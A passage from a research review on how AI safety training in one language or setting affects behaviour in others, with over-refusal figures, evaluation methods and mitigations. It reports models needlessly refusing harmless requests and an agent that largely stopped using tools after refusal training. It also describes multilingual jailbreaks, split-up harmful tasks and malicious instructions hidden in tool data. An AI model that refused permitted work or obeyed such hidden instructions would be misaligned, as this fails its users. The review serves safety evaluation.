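| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo became much safer but still refused a fifth of the harmless requests after DPO.

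Olmo's over-refusal rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.2% to 38.9% in Hungarian, but hardly changed in English (10.3% to 10.1%), so an English test would have missed the increase. Before the training, Olmo seemed to lack a general readiness to refuse in many languages. The training evidently gave it one, and the attack success rate in Hungarian fell from 27.3% to 1.7%, but Olmo didn't learn to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones nearly as well.

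### Languages left out of the training

Sixteen of the languages in the test were absent from the training data, and the models became much safer in those too.

| Model | Trained languages | Languages absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% to 2.8% | 15.1% to 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% to 2.0% | 16.0% to 2.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% to 1.1% | 11.0% to 2.3% |

These are average attack success rates (ASRs) before and after both stages of training, excluding English. Some individual results were weaker than the averages suggest. For example, in Zulu, which was not included in training, Apertus's ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%.

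Needless refusals spread to the same languages. Olmo's over-refusal rate, averaged from the published figures for the 16 languages, rose from 2.3% to 14.1%. In Icelandic it rose from 0.8% to 28.7%. Safety training in other languages therefore made Olmo safer for Icelandic speakers but also considerably less useful to them.

Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training instead of falling, even though Amharic was in the training data. The training may have made Olmo less safe in Amharic, but in at least one language the researchers could score fewer than 30 of the trained model's answers to harmful requests. If that language was Amharic, a handful of answers would account for the whole rise. The training may also have taught Olmo to give usable answers in a language where it had mostly produced nonsense.

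### How many of these refusals were needless?

Olmo probably refused fewer requests needlessly than the table suggests. Experts endorsed only 65% of MSafeTemp's "harmless" labels. They often objected that a softened or fictional request still sounded harmful, so some of Olmo's refusals may have been sensible.

When Neuwinger and colleagues had another model re-judge a sample of answers from Apertus-8B and Llama, most of the extra refusals after SFT turned out to be partial or hedged answers rather than complete refusals. They didn't include Olmo in this check, so we can't assume the same of it.

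Llama's result, however, may understate its over-refusal. The rate returned almost to where it began, but the DPO data contained harmless requests made in much the same way as those in the test. On OR-Bench, a separate English test of over-refusal, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the OR-Bench requests are actually harmful, which could explain part of the rise. Apertus-8B's improvement held on OR-Bench, where its rate fell from 82.6% to 34.6%.

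All four models also got worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and the other three lost between 7 and 12 points.

The refusals may not have caused this. In separate runs, Neuwinger and colleagues started from pretrained models and used only the safety data for SFT, without the general instruction data. Apertus-v1.5's score hardly changed, going from 67.6% to 66.8%, whereas it fell to 58.0% when the general data was included. Olmo's score rose from 75.4% to 80.8% after SFT on the safety data alone. The researchers suspect the quality of the general data, which seems right for these two models, though the older Apertus-8B lost about 5 points with or without the general data.

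### Does usefulness training undo safety training?

Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks, to study the trade-off in agents. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a new dose and entered it in the patient's records, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, scoring 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

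To get training data, Plaut ran 27 models on the tasks and paired high-scoring runs with low-scoring ones. Plaut then used DPO to train four open models for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, or for the average of both, and kept half of the tasks for testing.

Earlier work on chat had suggested that helpfulness training would wipe out most of the safety gains. The study measures how much survived with this formula:

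$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $\text{Safety}(S)$ is a model's safety score after safety training alone, $\text{Safety}(H)$ its score after helpfulness training alone, and $\text{Safety}(S,H)$ its score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The result is 1 if the helpfulness training had no effect on safety, and 0 if it left the model no safer than one trained only for helpfulness.

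With the stronger of two training settings, Phi 4 scored 2.66 after safety training, 1.55 after helpfulness training and 2.39 after both in sequence. Its persistence, the share of the safety gain that remained, is therefore (2.39 - 1.55) / (2.66 - 1.55), or 0.76. The average persistence over the four models was 0.84 with either setting.

Helpfulness didn't survive safety training nearly as well. When the order was reversed, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gains remained on average.

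This may have as much to do with the helpfulness training as with safety. On the models as their developers released them, helpfulness training raised the helpfulness score by only about 0.1 in three cases and lowered Llama's by about 0.3, while safety training typically raised the safety score by about 1. Weak training would undo little of the earlier training. Plaut is sceptical of this explanation but hasn't ruled it out.

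### The trade-off that joint training did not escape

Across all the training runs, the models that gained the most safety tended to lose the most helpfulness. A linear fit between the two changes accounts for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Models trained for both at once fell on the same line.

The tasks don't require this trade-off. Among the runs used as training data, safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), and GPT-5.1 averaged at least 2.2 on both. An agent can often score 3 on both by using its tools to find out what is safe, then acting. The training data contained runs like this, but the models didn't learn to produce them.

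One likely reason is a shortage of good examples. Training for both goals used about 2,100 or 3,600 pairs, depending on which model had scored the runs, while training for a single goal used more than 10,000. Plaut went through the smaller sets three times to compensate, but repeating examples is a poor substitute for having more. DPO may also be poorly suited to the problem, and the study tried no other kind of training.

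The size of the trade-off also depended on how two scoring models were assigned. In each case, one supplied the scores for training and the other tested the trained model. With the stronger setting, safety training based on GPT-5 mini's scores raised safety by 0.97 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.99. With Qwen 3 32B's scores, safety rose by 1.12 and helpfulness fell by 0.48. The difference could come from the training or the testing, but the results wouldn't vary this much if each gain in safety required a fixed loss of helpfulness.

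Some of the drop in helpfulness was also desirable. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, so guessing a patient's dose scores higher than asking for it, even though most patients would prefer the agent that asks. But this can't explain the worst results. In one set of runs, safety training lowered Llama's helpfulness score from 2.36 to 0.99, well below what an agent typically gets for asking a sensible question.

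### An agent trained to refuse

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) found a much larger loss of usefulness in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, a study of how safety changes during a session. They gave seven open models 400 harmful requests after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks. Every model was least safe when the harmful request came first. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 6% of requests at the start of a session and 58% after 20 ordinary tasks.

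One remedy they tried was fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the dataset from *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It has 18,749 examples, including harmful requests with refusals written by Claude 3.5 Haiku and harmless requests that Mistral-Large carried out with simulated tools. Some of the harmless requests are deliberately borderline, such as legitimate security testing.

The table shows how often Qwen acted safely, with the gain in percentage points.

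| Ordinary tasks completed first | Original model | After refusal training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.1% | 91.4% | 47.3 |
| 5 | 57.6% | 82.4% | 24.8 |
| 10 | 67.5% | 85.8% | 18.3 |
| 20 | 72.5% | 86.2% | 13.7 |

The training reversed the original pattern, making Qwen safest at the start of a session. After five tasks it was still safer than the original model, but by about half as much as at the start. The improvement seems to have carried over only partly to later in the session, perhaps because the training examples mostly taught the model to refuse a harmful request that came first.

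Qwen's success rate fell from 64.0% to 17.0% on BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests agents on multi-step tasks, and from 85.6% to 64.8% on API-Bank, which tests whether they make the correct tool calls. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had become overly cautious and largely stopped calling tools.

Zhang and colleagues had reported little or no loss from the same data. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on harmless tasks from AgentHarm rose from 53.4% to 64.2%, though the model also began to refuse 5.7% of them. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their harder tests, which probably explain part of it.

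But the starting models also differed. An agent that is poor at using tools can learn from Mistral-Large's examples, while a better one may pick up worse habits from them. So Qwen3-4B might have lost much of its skill even without the refusals. To check, researchers would need to train a copy on the harmless examples alone, which Sun and colleagues don't report doing. Their experiment shows that training on this dataset can ruin an agent, but not that the refusals were the cause.

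They also tried putting examples of refusals in the prompt, without any training. With 20 such examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks, up from none. On AgentHarm, the examples made most models safer, but Qwen3-30B acted safely on 22% of harmful requests, down from 63%. Nobody has explained why the examples made this model less safe.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Safety training has to cause some needless refusals in any model that can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that resembles it, because such a model can only become more or less willing to refuse both. Olmo's results outside English look largely like this.

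A model that gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can lower both its attack success rate and its over-refusal rate. Apertus-8B lowered both, which it couldn't have done just by becoming more cautious. The comparison between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 also suggests that the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't fixed, since the two models are equally safe but differ greatly in usefulness.

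There is some evidence of a deeper conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but also of overlap. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that the two goals conflict inside a reward model trained for both. But it also reports that a reward model trained only for harmlessness did better than one trained only for helpfulness on several demanding tests of helpfulness, including factual accuracy.

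Crude training data seems to explain much of the rest. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless cues that appear in harmful training requests, and reports that adding harmless examples with the same cues greatly reduces it. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports gains in both safety and helpfulness from judging the content of a model's answers instead of teaching it to refuse certain requests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must worsen the other.

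Better examples may not be enough for agents, because the same request can be legitimate from one person and criminal from another. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of training on inputs and outputs can make an agent act safely if the input doesn't show what the user intends or is allowed to do. That seems right when the agent has only the first message to go on. But an agent can often check permissions or ask a question before it acts, as Qwen did about the metformin, and training could reward it for doing so.

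## How can a developer detect harm in one context from training in another?

A developer can detect this harm most reliably by training two copies of one model, one on safety data and one on something else, and comparing them in every context where people will use the model. No experiment described so far does all of this. The method is simple, but it needs more test requests than most studies use, and faults in the tests can be mistaken for harm or hide it.

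### The test, step by step

1. List the contexts, including combinations such as Swahili with tools.
2. Write matched requests for each context, both harmful and harmless, so that as little as possible differs except the context.
3. Test the model in every context before the safety training.
4. Train one copy on the safety data, and a control copy for just as long on the same amount of other data.
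5. Test both copies with the same requests, judge and settings, and compare how much each has changed.

The list of contexts to test should include combinations, because weaknesses can add up. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with the request. The models opened the page 46.9% of the time when the request was in English, and an average of 67.4% of the time when it was in one of six other languages. A developer who tested tools only in English, and other languages only in chat, would miss this increase.

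Harmless requests help show whether a model has become worse at recognizing harm or just readier to act. Four closed models in the same study opened the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, while the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. Nawal and colleagues conclude that the models were less selective in Igbo. The results do show this, but the harmless rate could hardly rise above 95%, so the models may also have been readier to open any page. Harmless requests are more informative when the model initially acts on only some of them.

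The control data should resemble the safety data in length, language and format. If the safety data is in English and the control data is in Greek, a difference between the copies may come from the language. The developer should also keep any filter outside the model fixed, or switch it off. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 that block some requests, and adjusted them to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch. Such an adjustment could change the test results even if training had changed nothing.

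### Subtracting the control

The comparison in the last step is called difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one change from another:

$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $S$ is the attack success rate (ASR) of the safety-trained copy in one context, and $C$ is the control copy's ASR in the same context. The figures below are invented.

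| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained copy | 5% | 9% | +4 points |
| Control copy | 5% | 8% | +3 points |
| Effect of the safety data | | | +1 point |

Without the control, the developer would blame the safety data for all four points. Any further training would have caused three of them, so changing the safety data would fix at most a quarter of the problem.

Both copies start as the same model, so the two "before" figures cancel and the effect is 9% minus 8%. The developer still needs the earlier figure to see that users have lost four points of protection, whatever the cause. The full formula matters more when the two models start from different points, as two released models usually do. It is then valid only if both would have changed by the same amount without the safety data, which is hard to check.

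### The transfer matrix

A developer who trains in several contexts can arrange the effects in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training context and a column for each test context. In this invented example, each figure is the change in ASR, in percentage points, after subtracting the control. Negative figures are improvements.

| Safety training in | English chat | Greek chat | Swahili chat | English with tools | Average |
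|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | -20 | -8 | +6 | -2 | -6 |
| Swahili chat | -9 | -7 | -24 | 0 | -10 |
| English with tools | -4 | -2 | -1 | -21 | -7 |

English chat training raises ASR in Swahili by 6 points. A developer who looked only at the last column would still approve it, because ASR falls by 6 points on average. The average falls because of a large improvement in English, which does nothing for people who write in Swahili.

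Each row of the matrix needs its own training run, and usually its own control. A developer who plans to train only in English chat needs only the first row. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B separately in each of twelve languages, and their results form a twelve-by-twelve matrix. Their runs had no controls and started from a version of the model modified to remove its refusals.

### How many requests are enough?

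The worst cell in a matrix may be the worst only by chance, so the developer has to decide in advance how small a rise the test should detect. For two separate groups of requests, the number needed in each is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two attack success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, the developer needs 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,050 requests in each group. Detecting the one-point rise in the earlier example, from 8% to 9%, takes about 12,200 per group.

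Giving both copies the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed, because those that both copies handle the same way add no noise to the comparison. Suppose that on 4% of requests only the safety-trained copy gives a harmful answer, and on 1% only the control does. The difference is again 3 points, but about 430 requests are enough to detect it. If the copies' answers to the same request were unrelated, using the same requests would not reduce the number needed.

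Variants of one request provide less evidence than the same number of separate requests, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Neuwinger and colleagues built 216,486 HarmBench prompts from only 200 originals. Gupta and colleagues allowed for this by treating related prompts as a group. They measured conditioned divergence, the share of refused chat requests that lead to unsafe tool calls, and their figures are uncertain by up to 9 percentage points either way. Their test can reveal a large gap between a model's behaviour in chat and with tools, but would probably miss a rise of 3 percentage points after training.

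The developer needs several training runs of each kind to find out whether the result would recur if the model were trained again, because testing on more requests can't establish that.

Testing many contexts also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 contexts tested at the 5% level, one false alarm is expected by chance, and the chance of at least one is 64% if the tests are independent. Holm's correction, which Nawal and colleagues use, ranks the results by p-value. The smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 8% may then take about 2,000 requests per group instead of 1,050. A developer can use fewer requests by treating the first round as a screen and retesting only the suspicious contexts with new requests, since a chance result will seldom recur.

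### Translations that lose the harm

A harmful request can become harmless in translation. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint test by government AI safety institutes and other offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. The Cantonese evaluators judged answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" had expired in 2016. A request meant to test for copyright violations was therefore legitimate, and answering it was not a violation.

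Translation errors can also make a request vague or incomprehensible. Nawal and colleagues had two models check whether each translation kept the requested action, its target and its details. In Igbo, opened pages rose by 27.5 points on all the requests and by 23.3 points on those that passed the strictest check. Poor translation may explain a little of the rise, but most of it remains.

A faithful translation may still miss harms that matter locally, so some researchers adapt the requests. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) translated 100 harmful requests into seven African languages, then made a second version with African names, places and institutions. On the literal translations, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 3% in English and averaged 15% in the African languages. On the adapted requests, it was 23% in English and 28% in the African languages. Adaptation exposed many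 more failures, but mostly because the new requests were harder to refuse in any language. A developer who compared the original English requests with the adapted African ones would therefore greatly overstate the effect of language. To avoid this, the adapted requests also need to be tested in English, as they were in *TukaBench*.

### Judges that are weaker in some languages

To check how well model judges work, Akinode and colleagues had native speakers label 250 answers in each of six languages as harmful, refused or "deflected". A deflected answer was neither harmful nor a refusal, usually because the model seemed not to understand. The table shows how often each of three model judges chose the same label as most of the annotators.

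| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8% | 69.5% | 66.1% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 75.3% | 75.7% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.7% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.0% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 67.1% | 60.1% |

All three judges did worst in Amharic, the only one of these languages that doesn't use the Latin alphabet. The newer judges were only 3 or 4 points better on average, and both did worse than GPT-4.1 in Swahili. Some of the disagreements may be between "refused" and "deflected", which wouldn't affect ASR.

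The amount of text in a language doesn't reliably predict how well a judge will do in it. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with human annotators most often in Japanese (18.9%, compared with 15.0% in Telugu), so a developer can't assume that a judge is safe to use in every major language. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 33 papers that used model judges in such settings, only one of which combined the verdicts of several judges.

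The scoring method can decide the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that an attack using low-resource languages had a success rate against Qwen3 of 96% when scored by keyword matching, 58% by a trained classifier and 0% by a model judge. Without human labels, nobody can tell which figure is most accurate.

If a judge makes the same kinds of error on both copies, subtracting the control removes some of the resulting error, but the effect still looks smaller than it is. Suppose a judge catches 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A real rise in harmful answers from 5% to 8% then appears as a rise from 8.3% to 10.2%. Detecting it takes about 3,450 requests per group, compared with 1,050 with a perfect judge.

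Errors that differ between the copies are worse. The most common disagreement in the joint test was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and added some cautions about the law. The judge accepted this answer, but the human annotator did not. If safety training teaches a model to add warnings without withholding anything, such a judge will wrongly score the change as an improvement.

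Published error rates for judges also need checking. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge missed 9.6% of violations, but that is 26 misses out of all 270 answers that experts checked, including harmless ones. Based on the paper's other figures, about 195 of those answers were harmful, so the judge missed roughly 13% of the harmful answers.

A developer can do without a judge by making the model answer in a fixed format that a program can check, as *IndicJR* (2026) does for South Asian languages. But the format can change how the model behaves. Lemofouet and colleagues note that in this benchmark the format produced more refusals without stopping the attacks. It is safer to have native speakers label a sample of answers from both copies in every language, without knowing which copy produced them.

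### Models that look safe because they do less

A model that misunderstands a harmful request usually gives a harmless answer. In *TukaBench*, the average attack success rate was almost the same in English (15.8%) as in the African languages (17.2%). But refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, and deflected answers rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would therefore greatly overestimate how well the models protected African users.

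This can make an improvement look like harm when the model learns the language better. On Amharic requests written for African settings, Grok-3 gave harmful answers to 13.1%, deflected about 50% and refused 37%. The newer Grok-4.3 gave harmful answers to 18.4%, deflected 27% and refused 54%. A developer who measured only ASR would conclude that Grok had become less safe in Amharic, when it had become better at both understanding requests and refusing them. The extra harmful answers are still real, but adding safety data in Amharic is more likely to fix them than undoing the training.

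Tests of agents also need to distinguish between taking a harmful step and producing a harmful result. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B opened the harmful page for 64% of English requests and 98% of Swahili ones. But once it had opened the page, it gave a harmful answer 40% of the time in English and only 11% in Swahili. Judged by its answers alone, it would seem much safer in Swahili. Of the harmless answers the researchers examined from four small models in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% were real refusals. In about half, the model blamed language difficulties or wrote something unusable.

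Developers should report refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers separately. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), for example, reports a separate rate for irrelevant or incoherent answers. For agents, developers should also report how often the model used no tools, since not using tools was part of why Command-R looked safe.

### Government tests of agents in nine languages

In a later exercise, the same group of governments tested two agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or left out information the agent needed to ask for.

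The larger agent behaved acceptably in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. On average, the two agents did slightly better in English than in the other languages, but only the larger one showed this advantage individually. The researchers found no other consistent pattern between languages.

Language may still have made a difference. Each agent had 156 tasks per language and attempted each only once, so a gap of 2 points is about three tasks. By the formula above, a test of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. The scores also mix safety with skill, because an agent could fail some harmless tasks just by being unable to use its tools.

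Translating the tools could cause more failures that had nothing to do with safety. For example, a tool could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. The researchers translated tool descriptions, but translated tool and variable names only where programmers in the target language would normally do so. They still couldn't test every translated tool.

The judges were less reliable than in the chat exercise. One disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. Because the errors vary by language, they could produce a false gap between languages or hide a real one.

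Both exercises tested finished models, so they can't show what safety training did. Seah and colleagues treat the exercise mainly as a way to learn how to test agents. Their findings on translation and judging would be just as useful for comparing two trained copies of a model.

### Tests that resemble the training data

A test stops being informative if the model has trained on near-copies of it, as happened with Anthropic's blackmail scenarios. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough when one request has been translated and reworded many times. Neuwinger and colleagues split their 2,500 original requests into 2,000 for training and 500 for testing before making any variants, then kept every translation and paraphrase in the same set as its original.

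Training and test examples share a style when the same process produces both. A held-out evaluation is stricter because it keeps a whole kind of situation out of training. If training a model to refuse requests for help with fraud and theft also makes it better at refusing requests for help with stalking, it has probably learned something general. If scores improve on variants of the training data but not on the held-out kind, the developer has probably fixed the model's behaviour only in cases similar to the training data.

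Tests written after training also help, provided the developer identifies them. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had written after training. OpenAI also warned in the update that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### What developers report

Leading developers report on some contexts separately in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports separately on single harmful requests, needless refusals and longer conversations. OpenAI lists harmful requests to agents as a separate point in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, and says the model handles them more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

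A single score for agentic safety would hide a problem with Claude Sonnet 5 from the security researchers it affects. Anthropic found the model's agentic safety better overall than Sonnet 4.6's. But in cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests, as well as refusing malicious ones much more reliably.

These comparisons are between different models, so they lack the evidence needed to identify negative transfer. Customers choosing between two models may not care what caused a change, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix a problem.

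Industry descriptions of the problem can also mislead readers about its cause. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, warns that safety training can degrade when people prompt a model in other languages. The brief describes a safety gap, although that wording suggests negative transfer.

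Outsiders can measure the gap in a closed model but can't run the rest of the test, because they have neither the earlier version nor the safety data. Developers have both, and could publish results by context for the model before safety training, the finished model and a control copy, without releasing any of the three. If a control copy of their largest model costs too much, they could start with a smaller model, as Anthropic did when it investigated the blackmail.

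## How can such harm be prevented?

The surest way to prevent this harm is probably to include safety data from every important context in training. When that is too expensive, a developer can limit which parts of the model the training changes, correct training steps that would worsen behaviour in another context, or train the model to behave similarly in every context. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on safety gaps, so there is little direct evidence on whether they would also stop safety training from making behaviour worse in another context.

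### Dividing a fixed amount of safety data

The results of Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest that English safety data does much to make models safer in the larger European languages, but that some smaller languages need their own data. For agents, Anthropic's fixes suggest that what the model learns from the data matters more than whether the data contains tools.

A developer still has to decide how to divide a limited budget between languages. Suppose the budget covers 3,000 examples, and users write 90% of requests in English and 10% in Swahili. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are invented.

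| English / Swahili examples | ASR in English | ASR in Swahili | Average over all requests | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 / 0 | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 30% |
| 2,000 / 1,000 | 3% | 16% | 4.3% | 16% |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 / 2,000 | 8% | 7% | 7.9% | 8% |

Using 2,000 English examples gives the lowest average rate of harmful answers, while using 1,000 makes the worst-protected language as safe as possible but nearly doubles the average. The average is a reasonable guide to the harm ordinary users encounter, but the worst rate matters more for deliberate misuse because an attacker can choose the language.

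Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a way to favour the worst context during training. Instead of the average loss, it minimizes the largest loss in any context:

$$\min_\theta \max_c L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_c$ for its loss in context $c$. In practice, each context has a weight $q_c$, which the developer updates after every step:

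$$q_c \leftarrow \frac{q_c\, e^{\eta L_c}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{\eta L_k}}$$

The setting $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. If English and Swahili start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.9, setting $\eta$ to 1 gives them new weights of 0.33 and 0.67, so Swahili examples count twice as much as English ones in the next step.

Loss is an imperfect guide to safety, however. A model usually predicts Swahili less accurately than English whatever the subject, so its loss on Swahili refusals may stay high even after it reliably refuses harmful requests in Swahili. Group DRO would then keep giving Swahili extra weight for little benefit. Mistranslated examples could have the same effect, because the model may never learn to predict them well. Setting the weights by ASR instead would partly avoid these problems, but the developer would have to test the model repeatedly during training.

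It may be simpler to spend the money on contexts that benefit least from other contexts' data. On Llama-3.1-8B, English examples protected Portuguese speakers better than Portuguese examples did, so more Portuguese data would have been a poor use of a small budget.

### Training a small part of the model

In August 2026, *Who Bridges Safety?* tested whether safety spreads better between languages if training changes only the parts of a model that handle refusals. The researchers looked for neurons that contribute strongly to refusing harmful requests but matter less for ordinary ones. They then linked two neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests or if changing one changes the other. The linked neurons form a safety pathway for each language, which partly overlaps with the English one.

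Training updated only the parameters of the English pathway, which make up 0.46% to 0.71% of the model. The data consisted of harmful English requests with safe answers, plus translations of both. The table shows the attack success rate on MultiJail, averaged over 12 languages. LoRA is a common method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters.

| Model | Before | Random parts of the same size | Whole model | LoRA | English pathway |
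|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 24.5% | 24.9% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

Choosing the right parts of the model to train made a large difference for Qwen. For Llama, training random parts removed more than 70% of the harmful answers, so most of the benefit came from the data. On Gemma, LoRA did as well as training the chosen parts. The comparisons with LoRA and with training the whole model are not quite fair, because those runs used a higher learning rate and five passes through the data instead of three.

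To test whether the training also helped in untrained languages, the researchers left one language at a time out of Gemma's training. Averaged over five languages, the attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail, and from 3.7% to 0.7% on AdvBench-x, another multilingual test. It fell in every language, though only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali on MultiJail. They didn't repeat this test with ordinary training, which might have transferred just as well.

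Including translations in the training data for Qwen's pathway also lowered its attack success rate on MultiJail, from 23.4% with English data alone to 8.3%.

The training barely changed scores in mathematics and general knowledge. On XSTest, a test of over-refusal, Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 5.6%, while the other two models' refusals fell. But XSTest is in English, so it could easily miss a rise like Olmo's in other languages.

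Training fewer parameters doesn't rule out negative transfer, because two languages may still need opposite changes in the parts of the pathway they share.

### From file systems to other tools

In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) designed ReDiR to defend against harmful tasks that a user splits into several innocent-looking requests. It leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. Before each action, the model processes the whole session an extra time with a small add-on, which condenses the session into eight vectors. The model then chooses its action with those vectors added to its input.

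The researchers first stated each harmful task plainly in a single message and collected the model's own safe response, which was to stop. They then trained the add-on to make the model stop when the same task arrived in pieces, with a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour on harmless sessions.

All 55 training tasks used a file system. The table gives the results on 295 harmful tasks with eight other kinds of tool, including databases, online shops and code repositories.

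| Model | ASR without ReDiR | ASR with ReDiR | Deliberately stopped with ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 85.8% |

The last column shows that the agents nearly always avoided harm by stopping on purpose, not by failing at the task.

ReDiR's benefits carried over impressively to new tools, but the new tasks split up requests in the same ways as the training tasks. ReDiR helped much less on AgentDojo, where a tool returns data containing a malicious instruction. The attack success rate against Qwen there fell only from 20.7% to 13.1%. A developer should therefore not expect training against one kind of attack to protect against another, even if it works well across new tools.

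It also mattered which model wrote the safe responses. When Dai and colleagues trained Qwen's add-on on responses from Kimi-K2.5, the ASR on 30 harmful tasks was 36.7%, compared with zero when they used Qwen's own responses. The models that became less safe after copying o1-mini's refusals may have had a similar problem.

ReDiR caused no needless refusals on 50 harmless tasks, but a test this small can't rule out a true rate of up to about 6%. Training took 38 GPU-hours for Qwen, and the extra processing raised its average time per action from 10.2 to 12.7 seconds.

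Since the add-on doesn't change the original model, a developer could use it only for agents, which would prevent negative transfer to chat. Restricting an add-on to one language is harder, because people mix languages.

### Teaching an agent when to continue

An agent that learns only to stop when it encounters a hazard may abandon tasks it could finish safely. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, using 2,740 recorded tasks. In 2,199 of them, the agent completes an ordinary task. In 460, it encounters a hazard, such as a fake copy of a website, and still finishes the task safely. In the other 81, it refuses.

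After supervised fine-tuning on these tasks and reinforcement learning on ordinary ones, the agent's success rate on OSWorld, a general test of computer use, rose from 41.8% to 54.2%. The share of attacks it avoided on OS-BLIND, a safety test, rose from 5.0% to 64.3%. Although the reinforcement learning included no safety tasks, it lowered attack avoidance by only 2 points, which fits Plaut's finding that safety mostly survives later training for helpfulness.

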